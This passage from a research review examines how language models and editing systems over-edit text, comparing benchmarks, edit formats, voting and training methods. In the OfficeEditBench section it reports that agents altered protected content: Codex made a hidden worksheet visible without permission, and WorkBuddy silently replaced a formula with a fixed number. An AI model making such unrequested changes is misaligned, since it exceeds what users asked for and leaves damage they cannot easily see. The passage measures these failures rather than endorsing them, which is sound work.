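In the main experiment, the models had to write out the edited files in full. An agent with access to the files could in principle change only the relevant parts, or write a short program to make the edit. Laban and colleagues tested this by giving four GPT models a basic harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools. It let them read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with it:

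| Model | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

Even with tools, the models often wrote out the new file themselves instead of using code to edit it. GPT-4.1 ran code for only about 10% of its edits. GPT-5.4 ran code for 45%, and the tools hurt its performance much less. With tools, the models also read two to five times as many tokens, and long inputs tend to make models less accurate.

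The researchers left out edits that a short program could do by itself, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and many of the remaining edits reorganize the whole document. Tools are much better suited to replacing a single phrase, so this experiment provides little evidence about systems that make small edits by search and replace.

### How much of the loss is unrequested change

A low round-trip score doesn't necessarily mean that a model over-edited. One of the ledger tasks is to convert every amount to euros, and its reversal is to convert them back. The score drops if the model gets an amount wrong, which is a mistake in a requested edit, and it also drops if the model changes a payee's name, which is an unrequested change. The researchers compare only the start and end of each round trip, so they can't tell which of the two steps went wrong.

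Some of the loss clearly comes from the difficulty of the request. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0 on edits that needed one kind of operation, such as sorting, and 82.6 on edits that combined five. If copying errors were the only problem, the number of operations should matter less. The effect of document length is ambiguous, since a longer ledger has more text to copy but also more entries to sort or convert. So the average loss of 25% for the best three models isn't a measure of over-editing, and the published results don't show what share of it was unrequested.

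The test also misses some over-editing. The scoring programs are designed to ignore changes that don't affect the content, so a model could reword a recipe in a different voice and lose few or no points. The benchmark leaves out requests such as "improve the writing style" because they have no exact reversal. These omissions make the test understate over-editing, while counting botched edits makes it overstate over-editing, and the data don't show which effect is larger.

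A model could also score 100 by returning every file unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps. It judged that the model had carried out the instruction fully or partly in 93.8% of them, whether or not the result was correct. Even in round trips that scored below 20, the figure was 82.3%. But 16.7% of all steps were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to undo, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

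The benchmark is harsher than most people's work in one respect, because nobody corrects anything between edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification from May 2026, describes it as a stress test that doesn't measure task completion or user satisfaction. The note adds that the test harness was simplified, and that production systems can reduce the damage through repeated checks and field-specific tools. This is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of such systems. It also confirms the main finding, putting the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and under 1% for Python.

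### Newer models and better harnesses

The models in DELEGATE-52 date from March 2026 or earlier, and progress had been fast. GPT-5.4 scored 71.5, while GPT-4o, which is 16 months older, scored 14.7. Newer models will probably lose less content, though other tests from later in 2026 suggest that they still have trouble making only the requested changes.

*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) reports a test of twelve models on 200 programming tasks that required only deleting code. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 79.0% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 74.0%. Ten of the twelve failed mostly by leaving in code that they should have removed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 usually removed the right code, but then deleted too much or changed something elsewhere.

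The harness can matter as much as the model. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DocOps*, gave agents 210 tasks with spreadsheets, Word documents, presentations and PDFs. A task counted as a success only if the agent made the requested changes and also left certain other content and formatting intact. GPT-5.5 had very different success rates depending on how it could work with the files:

| How GPT-5.5 worked with the files | Tasks passed |
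| --- | --- |
| A fixed set of document tools | 13.8% |
| A command line | 52.4% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 64.8% |
| Codex, with written guides to each file format | 67.1% |

This supports Microsoft's point that results from a basic harness may not carry over to better ones. But the best combination still failed a third of the tasks, so it doesn't show that better harnesses solve the problem. A common cause of failure was what Jiang and colleagues call destructive editing, in which an agent flattens a structured document into plain text or breaks its formulas and tables. In other failures, the agent got the requested change wrong, so the pass rates don't measure over-editing either.

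### Checking required updates and protected content separately

Wu and Wu come closer to separating the two. Their benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and Word documents, including the corrected electricity total and the revised deadline described earlier. Each task specifies which updates the request requires and which content must stay the same. A program checks both, and the task passes only if every check succeeds.

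They published results in September 2026 for three commercial agents, with Codex running on GPT-6 Sol:

| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

On the easy tasks, which each needed a small edit to one file, Codex made all 50 requested changes correctly. It still failed eight tasks because a hidden worksheet called "Lists" had become visible. The workbooks may have remained usable, and someone checking the edited cell would have found the right value. But people sometimes hide a worksheet because they don't want others to see it, and the requests didn't permit the agent to reveal it.

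A conventional average would have made this failure easy to overlook. Protected content is worth only 10 of the 100 points on an easy task, so each of the eight workbooks scored 90, and Codex averaged 98.4 overall. WorkBuddy passed one more task than Codex but averaged 91.6.

On the medium tasks, Codex made every required update in 49 cases, and five of those failed because of changes to protected content. For WorkBuddy, the figures were 45 and eight. By this measure, roughly one in ten of Codex's otherwise correct edits and one in six of WorkBuddy's went beyond the request. WorkBuddy's 33 failures on these tasks break down as follows:

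| What went wrong | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Changes to protected content only | 8 |
| Missing or wrong updates only | 11 |
| Both | 14 |

Under-editing was slightly more common than over-editing, and the two often occurred together. In one case of under-editing, the user redefined a delayed flight as one at least 15 minutes late. WorkBuddy updated the rule but left a flight exactly 15 minutes late labelled "on time".

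In another case, the person who ran the test reported that WorkBuddy had replaced a spreadsheet formula for an average with a fixed number. The number was correct, so nobody looking at the finished sheet would see a difference until someone changed the source figures and the average stayed the same.

The hard tasks involve much larger files, up to 220,000 spreadsheet rows, 142 slides and 104 pages, and an edit may have to carry through a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. Nearly all the agents' outputs opened properly, but none met every requirement. The agents often changed protected content. Among the document files that opened, all 49 of Codex's, 45 of Doubao's 50 and 34 of WorkBuddy's 46 failed the check on text outside the requested edit.

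Wu and Wu point out that every hard task would have failed even if the checker had ignored these changes, because no output contained all the required updates. The average score for required updates, out of 100, was 44 for Codex, 41 for the files WorkBuddy delivered and 35 for Doubao.

The checker is also stricter than a person would be. In one medium task, it rejected a chart in which Codex had entered 20.075477 million megawatt-hours, because the reference file had rounded the figure to 20.0755. It may also have counted harmless changes to internal style labels as damage in some documents. No independent reviewers have confirmed the verdicts, and the agents didn't all run under the same conditions, so small differences between their results mean little. The 50 hard tasks reuse four sets of source files, so they are less varied than 50 tasks with separate sources would be.

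People don't do especially well under such strict rules. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) asked nine people and six coding agents to restore the formatting of one object in a Word document, such as a table or a picture. An attempt passed only if every formatting attribute that needed changing was correct. When the instructions spelled out each change, the people passed 50.0% of the tasks and the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, passed 62.9%. When they had to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document, the people passed 34.0% and the agent 40.7%. These figures cover only the requested changes, because Ding and colleagues score damage to the rest of the document separately. They are still a reason not to assume that a human editor would have passed the hard tasks in OfficeEditBench.

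## Systems that output edits instead of whole texts

A system that outputs only edits can't miscopy the rest of a document. To correct the sentence about school, it outputs three replacements ("go" → "goes", "days" → "day", "like" → "likes"), and an ordinary program applies them and copies everything else from the source, no matter how long the text is.

Researchers built many of these systems between 2019 and 2022, mainly to save computing time and training data. Protecting the user's text was a side benefit, and the protection is more limited than it first appears.

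### Tagging each word

The simplest kind of system is a tagger, which reads the whole sentence and gives each word one tag. A program then carries out the tags:

| Source | She | go | to | school | every | days | because | she | like | it | . |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag | keep | verb + s | keep | keep | keep | singular | keep | keep | verb + s | keep | keep |
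| Output | She | goes | to | school | every | day | because | she | likes | it | . |

The tags in this example follow *GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020), the small grammar system that later studies compared with chatbots. It has 5,000 tags. Most replace a word with a particular word or add a particular word after it. Another 29 make grammatical changes, such as turning a plural into a singular. A dictionary of verb forms supplies "goes" for "go", so one tag works for many verbs. The full list can cover 98.1% of the corrections in the CoNLL-2014 essays. Without the grammatical tags, a list of the same size can cover 89.5%.

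Two earlier taggers had shorter lists. *Encode, Tag, Realize* (Malmi, Krause and colleagues, 2019) introduced LaserTagger, which marks each word "keep" or "delete" and can add a phrase before it. The phrase must be one of the 500 that human correctors added most often in the training data, such as "the", "a" and "to". With these phrases, LaserTagger could fully reproduce only 40% of the human corrections in its grammar data. *Parallel Iterative Edit Models for Local Sequence Transduction* (Awasthi, Sarawagi and colleagues, 2019) introduced PIE, which has 1,000 phrases to add, 1,000 to use as replacements, and a set of changes to word endings.

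A short list limits over-editing because it limits what the tagger can add. PIE's phrases are mostly punctuation, articles, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and verbs, so it probably couldn't insert "local" before "school". A short list also limits corrections. GECToR can fix a misspelling only if the right word is on its list, so *An Extended Sequence Tagging Vocabulary for Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) adds a tag that passes the word to a separate spelling checker.

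The list doesn't limit deletions, which can do just as much harm. In one example from Malmi and colleagues, a statement that the postal service "was in no way responsible" became "was responsible". They found this kind of error in both LaserTagger and a model that rewrites whole sentences.

Each word gets only one tag per round, so some corrections take several rounds. GECToR turns "A ten years old boy go school" into "A ten-years old boy goes school", then into "A ten-year-old boy goes to school", and adds the full stop in a third round. Extra rounds give a tagger more chances to over-edit. In one of PIE's examples, a learner wrote "However, there are two sides of stories always." PIE moved "always" and changed "of" to "to". Those changes were enough to make the sentence grammatical, but PIE also inserted "the" before "stories" and then changed "stories" to "story".

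### Span edits and gap filling

Seq2Edits, from Stahlberg and Kumar (2020), in *Seq2Edits*, edits stretches of text instead of single words. For the sentence about school, it would output seven steps:

1. Keep everything up to word 1.
2. Replace word 2 with "goes".
3. Keep everything up to word 5.
4. Replace word 6 with "day".
5. Keep everything up to word 8.
6. Replace word 9 with "likes".
7. Keep the rest.

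It also labels each edit with a type of error, such as subject-verb agreement. It can use any words as replacements because it isn't restricted to a phrase list. Stahlberg and Kumar point out that a valid list of edits could even delete the entire source and insert a new text.

Other systems separate the decision to keep a word from the choice of new words. In *Felix* (Mallinson, Severyn and colleagues, 2020), a tagger decides which words to keep, puts them in order and marks the gaps, and a second model fills the gaps. This makes Felix much more flexible than LaserTagger, whose phrase list could reproduce 85% of the training examples for joining two sentences, but only 35% for post-editing translations and 17% for summarizing. Felix could reproduce all the examples. However, the second model can fill the gap in "She ___ to school" with "walks" as easily as "goes".

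EdiT5 (Mallinson, Adamek and colleagues, 2022) works similarly but writes the new words one after another, so each can depend on the ones before. Like Felix, it can move words, so it corrects "Who you are?" to "Who are you?" without deleting and rewriting anything. For training, the researchers chose edits that keep as many source words as possible, which encourages copying but doesn't require it. If the source and the target have no words in common, EdiT5 writes the whole output from scratch.

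The Levenshtein Transformer (Gu, Wang and Zhao, 2019, *Levenshtein Transformer*) alternates between deleting and inserting words. Each round uses three classifiers in turn, and the first decides which words to delete. Each round reconsiders every word, so the system can delete a word in the second round that it kept in the first. According to *Lexically Constrained Neural Machine Translation with Levenshtein Transformer* (2020), the rounds stop when the text no longer changes or when they reach a set limit. Gu and colleagues trained the system to translate and found that it could also post-edit translations.

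### Accuracy and speed compared with rewriting

Taggers corrected grammar about as well as the rewriting models of their time. These are results on the CoNLL-2014 essays:

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting model from 2019 | 67.7% | 40.6% | 0.598 |
| PIE | 66.1% | 43.0% | 0.597 |
| GECToR, ordinary settings | 66.7% | 49.9% | 0.625 |
| GECToR, cautious settings | 77.5% | 40.2% | 0.653 |

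With ordinary settings, neither tagger had higher precision than the rewriting model. GECToR had higher precision only with settings that make it change a word when it assigns a fairly high probability to an error, and not otherwise. So outputting edits didn't by itself make these systems more selective.

Outputting edits helped much more when there was little training data. Malmi and colleagues trained LaserTagger and a rewriting model on about 4,000 sentences. LaserTagger had a precision of 47.5% and a recall of 25.6%, compared with 6.1% and 14.1% for the rewriting model. For every 100 edits in the reference, LaserTagger made about 28 false edits and the rewriting model about 217. The rewriting model had to learn how to copy text from only those sentences, while LaserTagger could copy from the start. A rewriting system trained with 100 million additional artificial examples reached a precision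 of 70%, so enough data can solve much of the problem.

Systems that output edits were faster than models that rewrite the whole text, but how much faster depended on the comparison. PIE was 5 to 15 times as fast as a similar rewriting model. EdiT5 took 1.8 milliseconds per sentence and had an F0.5 of 0.716, while Google's T5 took 35.5 milliseconds and scored 0.724. But most of that difference came from EdiT5's smaller network for writing the output. With that part cut to a single layer, T5 took 4.7 milliseconds and scored 0.718. GECToR was ten times as fast as a rewriting model that considered 12 candidate outputs at once, but less than twice as fast as the same model considering only one.

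Speed-ups are largest on text that needs few changes. Seq2Edits was twice as fast as a rewriting model on beginners' sentences and 5.2 times as fast on those by advanced learners and native speakers.

Most of these systems are no longer used. Chatbots usually write out the whole corrected text. GECToR now serves mainly as a comparison, although it still scores nearly as well as the best prompted models, as described earlier. Researchers have also trained language models to output only edits. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which this shortened the output and kept quality about the same. Agents that edit code and documents commonly output edits in a format that a program can apply to the file.

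### Search-and-replace blocks, line diffs and tool calls

A language model can describe an edit to a file in several ways:

| Format | What the model returns | What the program does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search-and-replace block | An old passage and a new one | Finds the old passage and puts the new one in its place |
| Line diff | Lines to remove and lines to add, usually with line numbers and some unchanged lines around them | Finds the place by line number or by the unchanged lines |
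| Tool call | A request to run a function, such as one that sets a spreadsheet cell to 20 | Runs the function and reports the result or an error |

These formats overlap, since a tool call can contain a search-and-replace block or a diff.

Search and replace works only if the model's quotation of the old passage matches the document. The model might type a straight apostrophe where the document has a curly one, or unintentionally correct "every days" to "every day" while quoting it. A strict program then finds no match and changes nothing. This failure is fairly safe if the program reports it, because the model can try again. A lenient program accepts an approximate match, but it might choose the wrong passage.

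This check is still a major advantage over rewriting. If a model miscopies one token in a thousand, it will quote a six-word passage correctly about 99.4% of the time, counting each word as one token. When it misquotes the passage, the result is usually a failed match instead of a silent change to the document.

The program doesn't check the new passage this way. To replace "She go to school every days" with "She goes to school every day", the model has to retype "She", "to", "school" and "every", and could change any of them. Shorter passages leave less to retype, but they are more likely to match in two places. If a contract allows 30 days for payment and 30 days for delivery, a request to replace "30 days" with "45 days" doesn't identify which deadline to change. The program can change the first match, change both, or refuse and ask for a longer quotation. Refusing is the only safe choice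 when the user wants one deadline changed.

Line diffs fail when the line numbers are wrong. *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as an error that language models make when carrying out edits. Even correct numbers can become wrong as the edits are applied. If the first edit adds two lines, everything below it moves down by two, and a program that doesn't adjust for this will change the wrong lines. The program can catch such mistakes by checking that the unchanged lines around each edit match the document, unless the same lines also occur elsewhere.

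Line diffs also protect prose less well than code. Many text files store each paragraph as one line, so the model has to retype the whole paragraph to change one comma.

All three formats allow the model to replace the whole document. The old passage in a search-and-replace block can be the entire document, a diff can remove and add every line, and a model can use a tool to overwrite the file, as often happened in the DELEGATE-52 experiment. No text is then guaranteed to be copied unchanged. A program can reject any edit that replaces more than a set share of the document, but some requests require a large replacement.

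### Training a model to make precise edits

A model can be trained to edit precisely even if it writes out the whole edited text instead of a list of edits. Zeng and colleagues trained such a model, FineEdit, and used diffs only to select its training examples. Their collection, InstrEditBench, has more than 30,000 editing tasks with Wikipedia articles, scientific papers in LaTeX, code and database queries.

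To build the collection, the researchers had a language model write an editing instruction for each text, then had a model carry it out. A standard program, git diff, listed every difference between the two versions. A language model then scored each edit by comparing those differences with the instruction, and the researchers kept only edits that scored at least 9. When they lowered the threshold to 8, some edits made the requested change but also added spaces throughout the paragraph.

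Showing the judge the diff made the selection more accurate. People checked 100 selected examples for mistakes in the requested edit and for any change beyond the instruction. They accepted 94% when the judge had seen the diff and 85% when it had seen the full edited text. A list of differences evidently makes unrequested changes easier for a model to detect.

The best version of FineEdit has only 3 billion parameters, but its outputs were closer to the references than those of larger models. Its BLEU score was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.59 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 0.80 when given two worked examples. These Gemini models are now old, and Zeng and colleagues don't report the score for leaving the text unchanged, which could be high when most of it should stay the same. Some of Gemini's low scores may also come from the format of its answers. When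 asked to add a column to a database table, it returned a command that adds the column instead of the full revised definition, and the researchers counted this as an error.

FineEdit's mistakes built up when it carried out several requests in turn. Its BLEU score fell to 0.83 overall and from 0.85 to 0.70 on Wikipedia text, but hardly changed on code. FineEdit writes out the whole text for every request, so any part could change each time.

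Reviser avoids this by moving a cursor through the existing text. Its only actions are to insert a token, delete the token to the left of the cursor, move the cursor and stop. The editing version, Reviser-Edit, starts at the end of the source and works backwards. To correct the sentence about school, it would:

1. Move back two tokens, delete "like" and insert "likes".
2. Move back two tokens and then one more, delete "days" and insert "day".
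3. Move back four tokens, delete "go" and insert "goes".
4. Stop.

If each word and the full stop count as one token, this takes 11 actions, compared with 12 for writing out the sentence and stopping. The saving is small because the sentence is short and has many errors. In a 1,000-token report with three such errors, editing with the cursor would take fewer than 40 actions.

Diab compared Reviser-Edit with rewriting models of the same size (100 million or 300 million parameters) trained on the same examples. On CoEdIT, a collection of requests to correct grammar, paraphrase or remove bias, Reviser-Edit scored 7.2 points higher on SARI at the smaller size and 4.5 points higher at the larger. It needed a third as many steps. Its advantage came mainly from the requests to remove bias, where the rewriting models changed text they should have kept. But copying the source unchanged scored 57.9,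 slightly above the smaller Reviser-Edit's 57.6, so part of Reviser-Edit's advantage probably comes from making fewer changes. Diab notes that it left most of the texts it was asked to paraphrase nearly unchanged.

On grammar, the rewriting models did better, with an F0.5 of 0.36 to 0.40 compared with 0.27 to 0.32. They were also better at leaving finished text alone. Diab gave each model the reference as its source, with the original instruction, and counted how often the model returned it unchanged:

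| Texts | Size | Rewriting model | Reviser-Edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoEdIT | 100M | 41% | 31% |
| CoEdIT | 300M | 48% | 33% |
| IteraTeR (human revisions) | 100M | 30% | 5% |
| IteraTeR (human revisions) | 300M | 26% | 4% |

Reviser-Edit left texts unchanged less often than the rewriting model, even though it only has to stop, while the rewriting model has to copy every word correctly. Some of the instructions ask for a paraphrase, so a further change isn't always over-editing, but this doesn't explain the difference because both models received the same texts and instructions. One possible cause is that Reviser-Edit receives only the source and a record of its own actions, so it has to infer the current text. Diab tested only very small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the results show that a system can make needless edits even when leaving the text alone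 is easy.

### Changes that have to spread through a document

Outputting only edits protects text the model doesn't mention, but it also makes a necessary change easier to miss. Suppose a novelist asks a model to turn a character named Anna into a man named Tom. The model has to change every "Anna" and "Annie", the pronouns that refer to her, and perhaps a joke about her name, all in separate edits. If it misses one "she" in chapter 12, the program that applies the edits will leave that word in the text. Replacing every "Anna" at once is quicker, but it would also change any mention of *Anna Karenina*.

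A rewriting model has to write every sentence again, so it can update each one but may also damage it. The taggers help little because they usually work on one sentence at a time. An agent can search the document for the name and then check its edits, but a search for "Anna" won't find a sentence that calls her only "my sister".

An example from Zeng and colleagues shows that a small replacement can cause problems even in one sentence. The instruction was to replace "Falcon" with "Captain America" in a passage about "Sam Wilson, formerly the Falcon". FineEdit wrote "formerly the Captain America", which follows the instruction, but "the" no longer fits and the passage now says something different about Wilson's past. The researchers marked this output as correct. Gemini kept "Falcon" and added "known as", so it both under-edited and over-edited.

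### Confidence thresholds and limits on the number of edits

Deciding where to edit seems harder than deciding what to write. Stahlberg and Kumar tested this by giving Seq2Edits the locations of the reference edits. Its precision rose from 55% to 65%, its recall from 36% to 66%, and its F0.5 from 0.50 to 0.65. They attribute most of the gain to less confusion about which text to change. Exactly copying the text outside the edits doesn't help a system decide where to edit, so it needs another way to block needless edits.

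One option is a confidence threshold, which blocks any edit that the system considers too uncertain. Another is a hard limit on the number of edits. For example, suppose a system is at least 95% confident of its three corrections to the sentence about school, 40% confident of adding "very much" and 30% confident of adding "the local". The table compares a threshold of 60% with a limit of the three most confident edits:

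| Sentence | Threshold of 60% | Limit of three edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three clear errors | Corrects all three | Corrects all three |
| No errors | Leaves it unchanged | Adds "very much" and "the local" |
| Five clear errors | Corrects all five | Leaves two errors |

The threshold adapts to how many errors there are, while the limit works only when someone knows roughly how many edits the text needs.

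GECToR has two settings that raise the threshold for making an edit. One adds a fixed amount to the probability of keeping each word. The other leaves the whole sentence alone unless the estimated probability of an error is high enough. Omelianchuk and colleagues chose the values by trying random combinations on the BEA-2019 development essays. On the CoNLL-2014 essays, these settings removed about half of the false edits (from about 25 to 12 for every 100 edits in the reference) and about a fifth of the correct ones (from about 50 to 40). A user who wants as few unrequested changes as possible would probably accept that trade-off, but someone checking an important letter might prefer to see the doubtful edits as suggestions.

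There is less evidence on hard limits. The closest test limited GECToR to fewer rounds, which reduces the number of edits indirectly. With one round, a version of GECToR made 787 corrections with a precision of 72.3% and a recall of 38.6%. With four rounds, it made 958 corrections, and precision rose to 73.9% and recall to 41.5%. Stopping early therefore removed useful edits without making the rest more accurate. It can also leave a correction half finished, as in "A ten-years old boy goes school".

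How well a threshold works depends on the accuracy of the system's confidence estimates. If a model assigns a 95% probability to "enjoys" being better than "likes", a threshold of 60% won't stop the replacement. A threshold that works on learners' essays may be too low for a professional's report, where fewer of the suspected errors are real. A chatbot that returns search-and-replace blocks usually gives no probability for each edit, but a program can estimate one by repeating the request and counting how often the same edit appears.

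A limit on the number of edits can still be useful as a warning. If a user asks for one date to be corrected and the model returns 30 edits, the program can require the user's approval before applying any of them. The edits are already in a list, so the user can check them without rereading the whole document.

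## Instructions, voting and training that reduce over-editing

To reduce over-editing by a model that writes out the whole corrected text, a user can give it stricter instructions, a program can discard some of its edits afterwards, or a developer can retrain it. Instructions are the easiest to try, but in grammar correction they have had the smallest effect.

### Stricter instructions

CASS describes a 2026 study that tried to stop GPT-4o from overcorrecting 1,000 short English essays by Korean writers. The researchers told the model to fix only clear errors, preserve the writer's meaning and not swap in synonyms, but it kept going back to overcorrecting however they worded the instructions. Training it on about 500 examples of minimal correction worked much better, and larger training sets added only a little. A few teachers could write 500 examples themselves. The CASS post gives no scores,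 and GPT-4o is now an old model.

More elaborate prompts can help somewhat. Chang and Zhu (2025), in *A Chunk-based Chain of Thought Prompting Method for Mitigating Over-Correction*, had models correct Chinese in three steps:

1. Identify the kinds of error in the sentence from a list of seven, such as wrong word order or a missing component.
2. Split the sentence into chunks, check each chunk and how it fits with its neighbours, and match the errors to chunks.
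3. Correct the sentence with as few changes as possible, or return it unchanged if it has no errors.

In one example, someone writes that their father works at a company in Xiamen, gives the father's name as Li Hua, and ends with "so often not at home". A model asked to correct the sentence directly moved the name to the start. When it followed the three steps, it replaced "so" with "he" and kept the original order.

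On 1,000 sentences by native speakers, the method reduced DeepSeek-V2.5's overcorrections from 921 to 765, while missed corrections hardly changed (855 and 847). It removed 41% of the overcorrections for word-order errors but only 2% for badly matched words, perhaps because those have more possible replacements. On learners' sentences, precision rose from 30% to 37% and recall fell from 32% to 30%, so nearly two-thirds of the model's edits still had no match in the reference. GPT-4o mini's precision rose by only about one point on the same sentences. The method also takes three exchanges with the model per sentence instead of one.

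Recent models do very well on short tests of whether they can leave text alone. Novelcrafter, which makes software for novelists, runs *NC Bench*, a benchmark that uses objective tests instead of AI judges. The 200 models and settings on Novelcrafter's *Text Editing* leaderboard average 95.6% for preservation and 87.8% for transformation. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8 each score 100% for preservation in at least one setting.

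However, GPT-4o, which kept overcorrecting the Korean writers' essays, scores 95% to 97% on the same tests. The leaderboard uses 18 scenarios, only some of which test preservation, and Novelcrafter describes the benchmark as a work in progress. A near-perfect score shows that a model can preserve text in short, clear-cut cases. Correcting an essay is harder because the model also has to decide what counts as an error.

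### Keeping the edits that several attempts share

A program can remove some unnecessary edits by checking how consistently the model makes them. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe tested this in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*. They ask one model to correct the same sentence several times, with enough randomness to vary the answers. ERRANT lists the edits in each answer, and the program applies only those that appear in at least a set number of answers. The researchers expect grammatical errors to have few possible corrections and stylistic changes to vary more.

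Suppose a model makes four attempts at the sentence about school:

1. She goes to her school every day because she likes it.
2. She goes to the local school every day because she likes it.
3. She goes to school every day because she enjoys it.
4. She goes to school every day because she likes it very much.

| Edit | Attempts containing it | Kept if three must agree | Kept if all four must agree |
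| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| go → goes | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| days → day | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| like → likes | 3 | Yes | No |
| like → enjoys | 1 | No | No |
| insert "her" | 1 | No | No |
| insert "the local" | 1 | No | No |
| insert "very much" | 1 | No | No |

If three of the four attempts must agree on a change, the result is the minimal correction, even though every attempt contains an unnecessary change. Choosing the best single attempt could not produce that result. If all four must agree, "she like" stays uncorrected because one attempt fixed it differently. Voting can therefore miss an obvious error if there are several good ways to correct it.

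The researchers tested the method on nine benchmarks in seven languages, using models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and four worked examples in each prompt. They generated eight answers per sentence and chose the threshold for each benchmark on separate development data. This table compares a single ordinary answer with the result of voting. Scores are F0.5 or GLEU, both out of 100, and the Gemma column uses Gemma 2 for English and Gemma 3 for the other languages:

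| Benchmark | Gemma | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English web pages, F0.5 | 33.0 → 42.7 | 22.9 → 36.9 | 38.5 → 42.9 |
| BEA-2019 test essays, F0.5 | 59.5 → 64.0 | 54.0 → 63.1 | 56.3 → 68.7 |
| JFLEG, GLEU | 62.6 → 62.8 | 36.2 → 58.5 | 58.9 → 59.8 |
| Czech, F0.5 | 68.5 → 73.3 | 50.8 → 61.6 | 59.6 → 63.9 |
| German, F0.5 | 56.5 → 52.8 | 54.4 → 53.7 | 55.5 → 48.7 |
| Ukrainian, F0.5 | 40.3 → 42.5 | 9.2 → 22.0 | 35.8 → 38.0 |
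| Korean, F0.5 | 35.6 → 38.3 | 24.3 → 25.2 | 29.5 → 27.1 |
| Hindi, GLEU | 63.1 → 70.2 | 60.5 → 71.4 | 66.0 → 70.6 |
| Romanian, GLEU | 87.1 → 86.4 | 56.2 → 63.4 | 78.2 → 63.5 |

Voting improved 21 of the 27 scores. Some of Llama's large gains probably came from removing irrelevant text that the model added after its corrections, which is a different problem from over-editing.

Of the English benchmarks, the web pages have the fewest errors, so they are the closest to a fluent writer's text. For every 100 edits in the reference, Gemma's single answers made 64 correct edits and 153 false ones. Voting that required all eight answers to agree reduced these to 52 and 76. A user who wanted few unrequested changes would probably accept losing 12 correct edits to avoid 77 false ones, but Gemma still made more false edits than correct ones.

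Voting did worst on German, where the sentences need the most correction. Gemma's recall fell from 54% to 40%, while its precision hardly changed. But voting worked well on Czech, where the sentences also need a lot of correction, so the amount of correction needed doesn't explain all the results.

Voting can't remove a change that the model makes consistently. In one example, Llama changed a learner's "travelling" to "traveling" and "can not" to "can't" in at least four of eight answers. Those edits disappeared only when seven answers had to agree. A high threshold also removed some correct edits.

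Voting needs no training and works with models available only through a chat service, but generating eight answers takes more computing time. Scores levelled off at about four answers on BEA-2019 and eight on the web pages. Voting also made scores depend less on the wording of the prompt. Across ten prompts, Gemma 2's average F0.5 on the BEA-2019 development essays rose from 0.44 to 0.51, and the standard deviation fell by about half.

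### Provoking overcorrection and then filtering it

Voting can only remove edits, so it can't find an error that the model missed every time. Park, Do and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, tried to find more errors by provoking overcorrection. Their method, PoCO, prompts GPT-3.5 to "find as many errors as you can" and leaves out the usual request to preserve the sentence's structure. A much smaller T5 model then writes the final correction from both the source and GPT-3.5's version.

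They trained the small model on two targets for each sentence. Suppose GPT-3.5 returned "She goes to the local school every day because she like it very much." The targets would be:

| Target | Text | What the small model learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human correction | She goes to school every day because she likes it. | Undo the additions and fix the remaining error |
| Recovered target | She goes to school every day because she like it. | Undo the additions and keep the good edits |

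The recovered target deliberately contains an error, to teach the small model to concentrate on undoing GPT-3.5's unnecessary changes. Training on both human corrections and recovered targets balanced precision and recall better than training on either alone. On the BEA-2019 test essays, human corrections alone gave 74% precision and 70% recall, recovered targets alone gave 78% and 63%, and the mixture gave 78% and 68%.

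The filter removed most of the false edits and very few of the correct ones. For every 100 reference edits, GPT-3.5 made 69 correct edits and 64 false ones, and the filter reduced these to 68 and 19. Starting with GPT-3.5 seems to help the system find errors, since a similar T5 model on its own made 62 correct edits per 100 in Goto and colleagues' tests.

The results were weaker on the CoNLL-2014 essays. Filtering lowered PoCO's recall from 58% to 52%, and its F0.5 of 0.65 was below the 0.66 to 0.68 of several other trained systems. This may be partly because the researchers trained the filter on essays from the BEA-2019 collection.

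Larger language models were poor at filtering out overcorrections. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo the source, the overcorrected version and a cautious correction from a small trained model, with tags marking the differences. Both models found more errors, but their precision and overall scores fell, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse than GPT-4o mini. *Alirector* (2024) had already used a trained second model to reduce overcorrection in Chinese, which compares the source with a first correction and corrects the text again.

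### Training on sentences that need no correction

Developers can also train the language model to leave correct text alone. Older correction systems often made too few edits, so developers commonly removed sentences without errors from their training data. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz instead added sentences without errors. For each pair such as "Alice have a cat" → "Alice has a cat", they added a second pair in which "Alice has a cat" stays the same.

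They trained Gemma 2 (9B) on learners' writing with different shares of faulty sentences and tested it on the BEA-2019 development essays:

| Training sentences with errors | Correct edits per 100 reference edits | False edits per 100 reference edits | F0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 59 | 38 | 0.60 |
| About two-thirds, as in the original data | 57 | 26 | 0.66 |
| About 40%, with the added pairs | 53 | 21 | 0.67 |

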